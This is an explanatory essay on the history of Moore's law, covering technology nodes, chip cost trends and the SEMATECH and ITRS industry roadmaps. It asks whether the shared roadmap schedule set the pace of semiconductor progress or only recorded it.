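# Moore's Law as an Industry Target and the Limits of AI Acceleration

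## What did Moore's law predict, and what is a chip generation?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who then ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965 with an interval of one year. He lengthened the interval to two years in 1975. The industry kept doubling the number at a fairly steady rate until the 2010s, and from the 1990s chip makers planned that rate in shared documents called roadmaps. People now use the name for almost anything in computing that grows exponentially, but Moore's own claims were narrower and were at first about cost.

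A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many electronic components at once instead of wiring up separate parts. Most of the components on a modern chip are transistors, which work as switches: a voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. Factories called fabs build many copies of the same chip side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In lithography, the step that defines the circuit, a machine uses light to print the pattern of one layer on the wafer. The fab then deposits and etches material to follow the pattern, polishes the surface, and starts on the next layer. After the last layer, the wafer is cut into individual chips. Some have defects and are scrapped, and the share that works is called the yield.

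### Moore's two predictions

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to get the lowest cost per component. Packaging made up most of the cost of a chip at the time, and a package cost about the same however much the silicon inside it could do, so adding components reduced the packaging cost of each one. But larger circuits were more likely to contain a defect that ruined them, which lowered yield. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled sceptics arguing that if only 20 percent of transistors work, the chance that a circuit of eight works is 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three in a million. Real yields in 1965 were far better, but they still dropped once a circuit grew past a certain size.

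Cost per component therefore fell as circuits grew, reached a minimum, and rose again. In 1965 the minimum was at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The original law therefore described the circuit size with the lowest cost per component, not the largest circuit that anyone could build.

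Moore based his forecast on little data. He recalled forty years later that the line on his graph began with a single transistor from 1959 and ended with a device of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale, with only a few points in between. He extended the line for ten years because the magazine had asked for a ten-year forecast. He calculated that 65,000 components of the size already in use would fit in a quarter of a square inch, so his argument did not rely on components getting smaller.

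The number of components on a chip was still doubling every year by 1975, and Moore examined why. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) now plotted the most complex circuits on the market and split the growth since 1959 into factors. Sixteen annual doublings multiply the number of components by about 65,000. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spaces had let manufacturers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together, these gains explain a 640-fold increase, which leaves a factor of about 100. Moore attributed this to "cleverness", meaning the ways designers had stopped wasting space on the gaps and connections between components.

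Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer as before, but cleverness was close to exhausted. Intel was working on a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, whose active parts are packed almost as tightly as possible, and Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Of the sixteen doublings, larger chips had supplied 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6. If larger chips and finer lines continued at the same pace without cleverness, there would be a doubling about every 21 months. Moore later explained that the published figure came from rounding cleverness's share up to half, which leaves half as many doublings, or one every two years.

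Moore's new rate was about right, but the change came earlier than he predicted. He had expected annual doubling to last until about 1980 because of the new memories. Stray radiation from their packaging could erase several bits at a time, so they failed as products, and the rate of doubling slowed immediately. Mollick (2006), a historical study of the law, argues that it looks so accurate because of such revisions, with several different laws replacing one another under the same name, each fitted to the industry of its time.

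The most familiar version, a doubling every 18 months, appears in neither paper. "I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) traces the figure to dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. DRAM was the industry's highest-volume advanced product, and each new generation held four times as many bits as the one before and arrived about three years later, which works out to a doubling every 18 months. Moore's own explanation, reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, was that Dave House of Intel had combined a two-year doubling of components with the rising speed of transistors and concluded that computer performance would double every 18 months. Both accounts may be true, since the first concerns bits per chip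 and the second concerns computer performance.

These differences compound. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, every 18 months by about 100, and every two years by 32. The doubling time also depends on which quantity is measured. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. That measure leaves out the growth in chip size.

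### The technology node

Chipmakers move to finer lines in steps because a fab's lithography machines, materials and other equipment all have to work together at the new size. Each step is a generation of manufacturing technology, called a technology node, and the time from one node to the next is the node cycle. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the industry's international roadmap, defined a node as a reduction of the defining dimension to about 0.7 of its previous value. Starting from 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre), this rule gives 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22.

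Reducing a component's length and width to 0.7 times their previous values roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so each node roughly doubles the number of components that fit on a given piece of silicon. Halving the length takes two nodes.

That dimension was the half-pitch, which is half the distance (the pitch) from the start of one metal line to the start of the next in the densest wiring on a chip. The planners took it from whichever product had the smallest value, which in 2003 was DRAM. Makers of logic chips, which compute rather than store data, were already advertising "90 nm" manufacturing that year, although the half-pitch on their chips was 110 to 120 nanometres. ITRS staff asked around and learned that the companies were averaging the half-pitch with the length of another feature. The gap later became much wider, and a modern node name is a label for a generation rather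 than a measured length. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, reported that the "5-nanometer" generation of that year was really the 18-nanometre node under the proper definition. This matches the metal pitch that The Chip Letter gives for those chips, which is 36 nanometres, or twice 18.

### Design, process development and production

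A new chip depends on three kinds of work, which take different skills and often happen in different companies.

Chip design means deciding what circuits a chip will contain and where each component and wire will go. It ends with the tape-out, when the designers hand the completed layout to the fab. The layout then becomes a set of masks, patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer. A design has historically needed between 10 and 30 masks.

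Process development creates a new technology node by determining which machines and materials to use, in what order and at what settings, to make working transistors of the new size. The same process can then be used for many chip designs. A company can design new chips on an old process for years without bringing the next node any closer.

Volume production means running the finished process on thousands of wafers at a profitable yield. It can begin years after the first working sample. ITRS gave the example of a DRAM chip holding one gigabit, about a billion bits. A manufacturer showed one at a conference in 1997, and the roadmap put the first customer samples in 1999 and volume production in 2003. Under the roadmap's rules, production required one manufacturer to be shipping at least 10,000 chips a month from production equipment and another to follow within three months.

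Many firms do only part of this. "Fabless" companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make them. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) put fabless firms at a quarter of world chip sales in 2015. Intel did all of the work itself, and from 2007 it marketed its alternating schedule of new nodes and new designs as "tick-tock". In a "tick" year, Intel moved an existing processor design onto a new node. In the following "tock" year, it brought out a new design on the same node.

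### What a new node does to cost

A doubling of components would have little economic value if the chip also doubled in price. Flamm links the two with an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

cost per component = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per component

"Good" silicon is the area that ends up in working chips, so the first term already includes yield. A new node mainly affects the second term, which it cuts by about half. If a square millimetre of good silicon costs the same to process as before, the cost per component also falls by half with each node, and the annual decline depends on the length of the node cycle. A three-year cycle multiplies the cost each year by the cube root of 0.5, or 0.794, a fall of about 21 percent. A two-year cycle multiplies it by the square root of 0.5, or 0.707, a fall of about 29 percent. Over twelve years, the cost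 falls to a sixteenth of its starting level with a three-year cycle and to a sixty-fourth with a two-year cycle.

The assumption of constant cost per area is a fair approximation for the twentieth century. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer rose by 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, but yields also rose, so the cost per square centimetre of usable silicon changed much less. Larger wafers also helped hold down costs by spreading the work over more chips. Moore similarly observed that selling prices had stayed at around a billion dollars per acre of silicon throughout his long career.

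Against the record, though, 21 percent a year turns out to be too low. From 1974 to 1995, when new nodes came about every three years, DRAM prices fell by roughly 30 percent a year after adjustment for quality. Flamm's explanation is that cleverness had not run out after all. Each DRAM generation held four times as many bits, and with features at half the previous area the chip should have doubled in size, but it grew only about 1.4 times, because engineers had found tighter layouts and begun to build memory cells in three dimensions. That is a further factor of 0.7 on top of the node's 0.5. Flamm took this factor from DRAM data in the first place, so the good fit with DRAM prices is partly built in, although the price index itself uses no technical data. The calculation gives these annual falls in cost per component:

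| Node cycle | Smaller features alone | With DRAM's design gains as well |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 21% | 30% |
| Two years | 29% | 41% |

Later figures from Intel depart from the simple case in the other direction. Intel introduced a node every two years between 2002 and 2012, but the average area of a transistor shrank by 38 percent per node instead of 50, according to numbers Flamm read off a company chart. This was mostly because the wiring in processors had become more complicated. Processing cost per area rose by 5 to 8 percent a year, and the cost of a transistor fell by 14 to 18 percent a year, about half of what the rule implies for a two-year cycle. Flamm suspects that the area figures are trend estimates, not measurements, because they shrink by exactly the same proportion at every node. The chart also probably leaves out research and development, which matters for any argument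 about AI because the identity does not count the money that cheaper research would save.

### Forecast, target and physical regularity

Moore's law has never been a physical regularity like the rate of radioactive decay, which holds whatever anyone believes or spends. Physics limits how small a transistor can be, but Flamm found no technical or physical reason for the timetable on which transistors shrank, and that timetable has changed more than once.

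In 1965 Moore's law was a forecast, which can come true even if nobody hears of it. Moore later admitted that he'd had no idea how precise it would be. A target is a result that people commit money and staff to reaching, and when they reach it, their effort is part of the reason. By 1997 Moore was describing something like a target. He told Scientific American that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. The same doubling rate can be a forecast for an investor and a target for an engineer, and it appears as the same straight line on a graph in either case.

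Did a shared target set the pace of chip progress? If it did, would AI that makes chip research cheaper or faster lower the cost of keeping the schedule, shorten the schedule, or do both up to a limit? Do today's AI industry's published schedules, forecasts and proposed limits work the same way?

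## How did the semiconductor roadmap turn a forecast into a schedule?

Gordon Moore used his curve as a business tool well before the industry adopted it as a plan. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law to push Fairchild and Intel towards new processes and products, sell their chips, and outcompete other manufacturers. "Designed" seems too strong for 1965, when the law was only a rough forecast, but that was enough for these uses. A customer who expects components to cost a tenth as much in five years has a reason to design products around chips, and an engineer who is told that next year's chip should hold twice as many components has a target.

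Carver Mead, a computer scientist at Caltech, then checked whether the curve could continue by calculating how transistors would behave as they shrank. His analysis, which came out in 1972, supported Moore's extrapolation (Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). Mead later said that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going", and that people who believe in something put energy into making it happen.

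Intel could not keep pace with Moore's Law alone, however, because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and a few close associates promoted the law so heavily to the rest of the industry and later set up the roadmaps.

### Why chip makers needed a common date

A new node needs many new tools and materials at once. A lithography machine that prints finer lines is useless without masks that carry the finer pattern, a resist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer) that can hold it, and instruments that can check the result. The wafers and test equipment may have to change too. Most of these come from separate specialist firms, which must start work long before they can sell anything. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), suppliers have to deliver trial versions of tools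 and materials two to three years before chip makers first need them for production.

Suppose a resist maker gets ready for a new node in 1998, but the lithography machine arrives in 2001. The resist maker earns nothing from its investment for three years and will probably be more cautious next time. If every supplier waits to see what the others do, the node will be late even if nobody has a technical problem. A published date helps because each firm can start work assuming the others are starting too. A coordination target is a rate or date that firms plan around because they expect other firms to do the same.

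*Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu's study of the roadmap documents, notes that US chip makers set up a joint body to fund university research in 1982 because they could no longer afford to duplicate each other's work. They were under pressure from Japanese competitors, which had pooled their research in government-backed consortia during the 1970s. By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms had overtaken US firms in the world chip market.

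The US industry and government responded in 1987 with a consortium of their own, SEMATECH ("semiconductor manufacturing technology"). Its fourteen founding companies had about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity, according to *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019). The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year until 1996, and the companies paid dues and sent staff to a shared fab in Austin, Texas. Foreign firms could not join at first. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that SEMATECH turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, even though NEC had a factory in the US.

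### From the SEMATECH workshops to the first roadmap

*International Technology Roadmaps* is an insider account by William Spencer, who became SEMATECH's chief executive, and Thomas Seidel, who chaired one of the roadmap's working groups. It describes how SEMATECH began planning before it had a building. From June 1987 to March 1988, about 20 planners from the future member companies led workshops on lithography, etching, packaging, robotics and other subjects. The results formed the basis of SEMATECH's first five-year plan.

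The planners at the lithography workshop had to choose a direction quickly because new lithography machines take so long to develop, but they could foresee little. Their goal was to print lines of 0.35 micrometres (350 nanometres) by 1993. For each option, including printing with X-rays, they considered the masks, resists and measuring instruments it would require. Nobody at the workshop planned on stretching I-line, an existing ultraviolet method, to 0.35 micrometres, but the industry decided to do so in 1994.

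The next plan, MicroTech 2000, called for a 0.12-micrometre process by the year 2000, about one generation ahead of the forecasts. The test product would be a one-gigabit static random-access memory (SRAM), which is faster than DRAM but takes up more space per bit. The plan came out of an April 1991 workshop in North Carolina, where the White House science office and a national advisory committee on semiconductors, created by Congress in 1988, brought together nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry generally thought that it could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so was worth the money.

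The advisory committee was due to close in 1992, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade body, to continue the work. The association formed a technology committee headed by Moore, then chairman of Intel. The committee organised a new plan with a wider scope instead of carrying out MicroTech 2000. This 1992 roadmap set out needs for five successive generations over the 15 years to 2007, while MicroTech 2000 had covered only what was needed to reach a single generation early.

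MicroTech 2000 scheduled both the 0.12-micrometre process and the one-gigabit SRAM for 2000, four years earlier than the 1992 roadmap did. Definitions may account for part of the gap, since MicroTech 2000 aimed for engineering samples and early production. Still, the roadmap's planners had a report arguing that the faster schedule was feasible, and they returned to the historical trend of one node every three years.

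Spencer and Seidel present the roadmap as a way for the US to keep its lead in an essential industry. Lécuyer argues that Moore and his successors deftly managed the roadmaps to Intel's advantage, and that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Moore's two jobs make Lécuyer's account easy to believe, but both accounts could be true. Every US chip maker that bought equipment from the same suppliers benefited when it arrived on time, and Intel may have benefited the most.

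### How the planners set the rate

About 200 people met in Irving, Texas, for three days in November 1992 to settle the first roadmap. They worked in 11 groups, each covering one area such as lithography, packaging, chip design or factory systems. Each group had already written a draft, called a "strawman", and revised it after comments. The organisers circulated the revised drafts before the meeting and marked the main points of disagreement.

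At the meeting, the groups alternated between separate and joint sessions, because one group's solution often created a problem for another. The lithography group, for instance, had to talk to the groups for materials and for interconnect, the wiring that joins the transistors. The sessions continued until the groups agreed, and anything still unsettled by the last day went to an open debate.

The groups received a starting table of overall characteristics for each generation, which already assumed that feature sizes and chip complexity would follow their historical trends. They therefore mostly debated what each area had to deliver to keep up that rate, and much less what the rate should be.

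The figures for DRAM show how much improvement this assumption required. Chip capacity was to rise from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007, or about 1,000 times. Cutting the smallest features from 0.5 to 0.1 micrometres would fit 25 times as many into the same area, and chips would grow from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres, another factor of 7.6. Together these multiply to about 190, so the remaining factor of 5.4 had to come from tighter layouts, the "cleverness" that Moore in 1975 had thought was almost exhausted.

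The planners also had to keep the chips affordable. Smaller components would not be much cheaper if silicon cost more to process, so the 1992 roadmap required processing cost to fall from $4.00 per square centimetre in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. The planners then divided this cost among the steps of production. Lithography received 35 percent, or $1.40 per square centimetre in 1992 and about $1.23 in 2007, and metal wiring and etching received 25 percent. A machine that printed fine enough lines but cost too much to run would therefore not meet the plan. Spencer and Seidel describe the 1992 roadmap as the first industry roadmap to treat production cost as a key measure.

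For the 1994 edition, the organisers merged the 11 groups into eight and had them reach agreement beforehand, so almost 300 people could finish the open debate in one day in Boulder, Colorado. The new edition extended the plan to 2010 and to features of 0.07 micrometres. Schaller quotes its second paragraph, which gives "an extension of industry history according to Moore's law" as a central assumption. The organisers took this to mean that complexity would quadruple every three years, the same rate as DRAM's doubling every 18 months.

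Many experts objected that the industry would find this pace extremely hard to keep up. But in the words of Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", and the coordinating committee went ahead with the historical rate. To slow down, the participants would have had to agree on when to start and by how much, and any slower rate would have suited some companies better than others. They could keep the historical rate as the default without negotiating these details because everyone already knew it.

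Later planners sometimes chose openly between rates. By 2000 new nodes were coming every two years, and the committee then in charge of the international roadmap (ITRS) had to decide what to expect next. It first moved the 130-nanometre node forward from 2002 to 2001, then set out three options for later nodes. The most cautious kept the 100-nanometre node in 2005, as in the 1999 edition, and a middle option moved it to 2004. The option labelled "most aggressive" called for 90 nanometres in 2004. The committee used the aggressive option for its 2000 tables, and the 2001 edition kept the same dates. All three options returned to a three-year cycle after 2001, so the committee treated the two-year pace as temporary even in its most optimistic option.

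The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) explains that working groups tended to become conservative when they wrote down their own detailed requirements. The committee set ambitious overall targets to counter this with a "top-down business incentive", based partly on the economic value of keeping up the historical rate. The published schedule therefore reflected both what specialists thought their field could do and pressure to do more from a committee that wanted to maintain the trend.

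### The international editions

By the late 1990s the industry was too international for a purely American roadmap. Chip makers had factories in several regions, and the best supplier of a given machine might be in Europe or Japan. The US association had given away its earlier roadmaps to readers worldwide, which made sense if it wanted suppliers everywhere to work to the same dates. In April 1998 it invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to help write the next one. The five groups revised the tables of the 1997 US edition that year and published the first full International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999. They then wrote a complete edition every odd-numbered year and updated the tables in between.

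The process grew with the membership. 839 experts volunteered for the 2001 edition: 324 from the US, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. A little over half worked for chip makers, and most of the rest were split about evenly between suppliers and research bodies such as universities. Each region had its own working groups, which sent one or two people to the international group for their subject, and the international groups met three times that year. Flamm writes that no other global high-technology industry had all its major producers coordinate the direction and timing of new manufacturing technology in such detail. Flamm is not a detached observer, because as a US official he helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms.

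### How to read a requirements table

Most of the roadmap's content was in its requirements tables. Each column was a year, and each row was a property of the chip or the process, such as line width, insulating layer thickness or defects per wafer. Each cell held the value the industry needed to reach for production to begin that year. The years referred to the first companies to reach production, so most factories would get there later and some never would.

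According to Kyu, planners could fill in such a table for 15 years ahead because of rules that the engineer Robert Dennard published in 1974. If engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, its switching delay falls by that factor and its power use per unit of area stays the same. With a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same space. Once the planners had chosen a line width for a given year, they could therefore calculate many of the other values the chip would need.

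In the roadmap's tables, the background colour of each cell showed how close the industry was to meeting that requirement. In the 2001 edition, white meant manufacturers had a workable solution and were improving it. Yellow meant they knew of a solution but still had to develop it. Red meant nobody knew of a solution that would work in a factory. A block of red cells across a table was called the "red brick wall". Later editions added a fourth mark for cases in which a temporary fix would let production start on time.

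One row of the 2001 edition, which Kyu reproduces, gives the size of a DRAM cell, the part of the chip that stores one bit. To work out this number, the planners multiplied the square of the half-pitch by a factor that describes how compact the layout is. The factor is the number of squares, each one half-pitch wide, that would cover the same area as the cell. It can be recovered by dividing the published cell size by the square of the half-pitch:

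| Year of production | Half-pitch (nm) | Cell size (square micrometres) | Layout factor | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | 0.135 | 8 | White |
| 2003 | 100 | 0.060 | 6 | Yellow |
| 2007 | 65 | 0.025 | 6 | Yellow |
| 2010 | 45 | 0.0122 | 6 | Yellow |
| 2013 | 32 | 0.0041 | 4 | Red |
| 2016 | 22 | 0.0019 | 4 | Red |

Over the 15 years, the cell was to shrink to about a seventieth of its original area. Finer lines would reduce the area by a factor of 35, and a better layout would halve it again. From 2010 to 2013, the cell had to shrink to a third of its area in a single node, but finer lines alone would only have halved it. The colours change in the same years as the layout factor, which suggests that the layout was a large part of what engineers did not yet know how to do, although the finer lines may have worried them too.

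The planners repeatedly revised this requirement. The 2001 edition set the cell size for 2013 at 0.0041 square micrometres. The next three editions relaxed it to 0.0061, the 2009 and 2011 editions tightened it to 0.0038 and then 0.0031, and the 2013 edition set it at 0.0047. The 2001 figure was closer to the final one than any of the revisions in between, though that may be luck. Kyu finds that the industry knew of a solution by 2007 and had it ready for production by 2013, and argues that researchers narrowly met the deadline because the red cells had prompted them to start early.

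Readers often ignored the colours. The 2001 ITRS said that people tended to treat every number as sure to happen, and called this "a serious mistake". Engineers would probably reach some red values, perhaps late, by methods that nobody had yet proposed. They would never reach others, either because they found a way to avoid needing them or because progress stopped. The 1999 edition had warned that a lack of solutions could block further shrinking by 2005, but the industry then moved through its nodes so quickly that the 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003.

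The tables also made it easy to change the whole schedule at once. The working groups could tie each of their rows to a main row such as the half-pitch. If the committee moved the half-pitch target a year earlier, the dependent requirements for layers, materials and equipment moved with it by default. A working group that thought the new date unrealistic had to argue for an exception.

### What people did with the roadmap

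Companies used the roadmap to plan their own development and decide which investments to make first. Suppliers used it to work out when chip makers would want a new machine and what it would have to do. The US government consulted it when setting priorities for semiconductor research. SEMATECH went furthest, adopting the roadmap as its strategic plan and arranging its departments to match the roadmap's subjects.

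The planners expected different groups to fund different parts of the 15-year roadmap. In the 1994 edition, they compared the nearest generations to "paved roads", where the technology was proven and each company would fund its own work. Later generations were unimproved roads and footpaths, meaning alternatives that still needed testing. Companies, universities and government would share the cost of that work. The most distant generation had only "trails yet to be blazed", and for this the planners looked mainly to universities, government laboratories and consortia. A professor could use the red cells as a list of problems the industry would need solved in about ten years.

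The exercise also revealed neglected work. The 1992 groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board started new programmes in those areas the next year. The groups also found that most companies had no department in charge of several subjects that affected everyone, such as measurement and contamination control, and often no budget for them. Later editions gave these subjects their own working groups. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year, which was small by the industry's standards.

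The planners deliberately left some things out of the roadmap. They named possible solutions only as examples because they did not want to discourage better ideas, and the surprise success of I-line lithography suggests that this was wise. Kyu points to two larger gaps. The roadmap did not analyze whether customers would buy the chips, and it did not set out which companies would carry out the research or what their budgets would be. A company's internal roadmap would normally cover both. Kyu therefore compares the industry roadmap to advice from expert consultants, which managers can follow or ignore.

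### Antitrust law and the disclaimer

Competitors who discuss when they will all introduce new technology risk violating antitrust law, because an agreement to hold a product back, for example, would limit competition at their customers' expense. The US Congress reduced this risk for research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Ventures that register with the government are also liable only for the actual damage they cause, instead of the usual three times that amount. SEMATECH was a registered venture, and Flamm argues that the US and international roadmaps flourished under this protection.

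The roadmap's targets were not binding. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) states on its title page that it is for "technology assessment only" and disregards commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. The 2011 edition repeats this notice and adds that nobody should use the targets as a basis for legal claims in a commercial dispute. It also states that companies that help write the roadmap do not commit themselves to meeting its targets. A chip maker could therefore not sue a supplier for missing a roadmap date, and a company that fell behind did not owe the others an explanation.

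The roadmap was an unusual schedule because nobody had to keep to it. The pressure came from what each company expected its rivals to do. In a 1996 interview that Schaller quotes, Moore gave the published roadmap as one reason why the law "sort of drives itself". Fifteen years later, the ITRS was more guarded. It said that its purpose was more to show where research should focus than to forecast, but accepted that the roadmap had to some extent become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies had measured themselves against each other by its targets.

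## Did the shared schedule set the pace of progress?

Chip makers published a schedule, and for decades progress roughly matched it. The match alone is weak evidence that the schedule affected the pace, because the planners had based their rate on past progress, and any decent forecast would have matched too. The stronger, causal claim is that if the industry had shared a different expectation, such as a new node every four years, nodes would have arrived at a different pace.

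If the shared schedule set the pace of progress, changes in the schedule should have come before changes in pace, and firms should have spent more when the schedule got harder to keep. If the planners only recorded progress, they should have changed the schedule after the pace changed, and their forecasts of a slowdown should have had no effect. Until 1992 the schedule was an informal expectation that everyone in the industry knew. From then on there was also a set of tables with dates, and either the expectation or the tables could have influenced the pace without the other.

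### Why keep to a date that nobody enforces?

Schaller reports Moore's explanation in 1996 that everyone in the industry knew a company would fall behind if it didn't stay on the curve. Malone, an industry commentator whom Schaller also quotes, turned this into advice that companies should expect their competitors to have twice the companies' current processing power in 18 months.

Flamm made a similar point in economic terms in 2004. Companies kept to the Moore's law timetable because they believed all their competitors would, though it probably wouldn't have been the most profitable choice if their rivals had followed a different one. Flamm thinks this describes DRAM especially well, since everyone in that market came to accept that a new generation would arrive every three years.

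The argument depends on what a company would do if it expected its rivals to go slower. Suppose a DRAM maker can develop the next node in three years or, at a higher cost, in two. It might choose whichever pace it expects its rivals to choose. The industry could then settle at either pace, and the shared expectation would decide which. But being first might be so profitable that the company would choose two years whatever it expected. In that case competition and engineering would set the pace, and a published date would not affect it. Flamm's account holds only if the industry was in the first situation at least some of the time.

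The best evidence that the shared schedule set the pace would be a time when companies could have gone faster but held back because nobody else was going to. The closest case is MicroTech 2000, a plan for a 0.12-micrometre process by 2000, which the 1992 roadmap put back to 2004. The industry accepted that the earlier date was possible but doubted that it was worth the money. Chip makers reached the 130-nanometre (0.13-micrometre) node in 2001, much closer to the date they had rejected than to the one they had adopted. This is consistent with the idea that the three-year interval between chip generations was partly a habit. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that demand for chips grew enough during the 1990s to make a faster pace worth paying for.

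Expectations probably mattered more to suppliers than to chip makers, because a chip maker that is early can sell better chips, while a resist maker that is early has no customers. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, a set of slides by Flamm from about 2004, describes how this problem grew as the industry split up. Separate firms took over packaging and testing in the 1960s, and materials and equipment in the 1970s. Companies that only designed chips appeared in the 1980s, and foundries in the 1990s. Only the largest chip makers still tried to coordinate a whole new generation by themselves, at great expense and with much of the benefit going to other firms. Everyone else planned by Moore's law. If this is right, a shared schedule should have had more influence in the 1990s than in the 1960s, when a company like Fairchild did more of the work itself.

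Customers planned around the curve too. Schaller cites Nathan Myhrvold, then head of advanced technology at Microsoft, who counted the lines of code in the company's products. Its version of the programming language Basic grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later. Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million. Programmers could write such large programs because they expected memory to get cheaper, and people who wanted to run them had to buy newer chips, which helped pay for the next generation. Schaller admits it is hard to tell whether the software followed the chips or the other way round.

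Much of the support for the view that Moore's Law was self-fulfilling comes from people in the industry explaining their own decisions. Carver Mead, who had done the early calculations on shrinking transistors, said that after several successful generations people could believe in a couple more without seeing how to get there. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable, and that it became an expectation companies worked to meet to avoid falling behind. Such testimony is good evidence that engineers had the target in mind, but much weaker evidence of how fast they would have gone without one, since none of them could observe that.

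DRAM makers that were late with the 64-kilobit generation, around 1980, struggled to compete, according to Mollick's history of Moore's law. Most American manufacturers tried to get a head start on the following generation by building its new techniques into their 64-kilobit chips, and ran into delays. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of making a DRAM chip falls quickly as a factory makes more of them, so the early firms could keep cutting prices, while latecomers started with high costs after prices had already dropped. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips at enormous expense. By 1983 Japanese companies had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

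Mollick draws a different conclusion from this than Flamm does. Before the Japanese entered the market, a delay at a few American firms would have pushed back the whole generation of chips and flattened the curve. International competition kept the curve straight because some company would always be on time. The American firms lost out when they tried to get ahead of the curve as well as when they fell behind it. But they lost out to rivals with real chips to sell, and would have lost just as much if nobody had ever heard of Moore's law.

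### A target that kept changing

Mollick's main argument is that people kept adjusting Moore's Law to match what the industry had already done. If so, the law cannot have been a single target that guided the industry for 40 years. The best-known adjustment came in 1975, when Moore changed the doubling period from one year to two. The quantity being measured also changed. Moore had already switched from measuring the cheapest circuit size to measuring the most complex circuits on sale. By the early 1980s people were applying the law to the density of DRAM chips, and they later extended it to the speed of processors.

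Early growth also looks smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Four years later, he explained that it had been difficult to find any products from those years that came close to the complexity manufacturers could have achieved. Leaving those years blank made sense for his purpose, which was to plot the limit of what was commercially possible. But Robert Noyce, Moore's Intel co-founder, reused the graph in two widely read magazine articles in 1977 and dropped the label limiting it to "complex" circuits. Readers saw what looked like almost 20 years of unbroken growth. Mollick thinks these articles did much to create the popular belief in an exact law, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

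Moore did not at first see the 1975 version as a target. "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it," he told Mollick in 2005. The two-year rate was also loose enough to fit a range of outcomes. The 26-month doubling that Mollick measured in DRAM density became known as "Moore's law" after the industry had settled into it.

All this counts heavily against the self-fulfilling account for the 1960s and much of the 1970s, but less so for later decades. Mollick finds that the pace was stable from the late 1970s. He attributes that stability to international competition at first, later reinforced by the roadmaps, among other things. The 1990s offer a much better test, because from 1992 the planners wrote down dates for specific nodes years in advance, and nobody could quietly reinterpret them afterwards.

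### The roadmap and the speed-up of the 1990s

New nodes had arrived about every three years since the 1970s, and the 1992 and 1994 roadmaps assumed this pace would continue. But chip makers introduced the 250-nanometre node in 1997, a year earlier than the 1994 edition had scheduled. According to Flamm, the planners responded in the 1997 edition by allowing two years for the next node, 180 nanometres, instead of returning to three. It arrived on time in 1999.

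So far, the schedule seems to have both followed the industry and led it. The planners had not called for the early arrival of 250 nanometres, but they had called for 180 nanometres two years later, and suppliers knew the new date while they worked. The ITRS committee's account, from 2000, is a little different. It says that the planners moved the 180-nanometre node forward by a year, to 1999, while preparing the international edition, after noticing that the industry had sped up since the 1997 roadmap. If so, they were again reacting to the industry, and the case that the schedule led it is weaker.

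The 1999 edition is a cleaner test because it scheduled a slowdown. It put the 130-nanometre node in 2002, three years after the previous node. The committee had discussed moving the date to 2001 and had seen signs that the industry was heading that way, but it kept to 2002. Chip makers introduced the node in 2001 anyway. Flamm says that they "ignored" the forecast, which is fair for the 1999 edition, but the committee had already corrected the forecast in its 2000 update, citing the acceleration it had observed.

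When the official schedule was three years, companies and their suppliers did not slow down to match it, contrary to what a strong version of the self-fulfilling account would predict. Companies could therefore beat the published target, and when enough of them were about to, the planners revised it.

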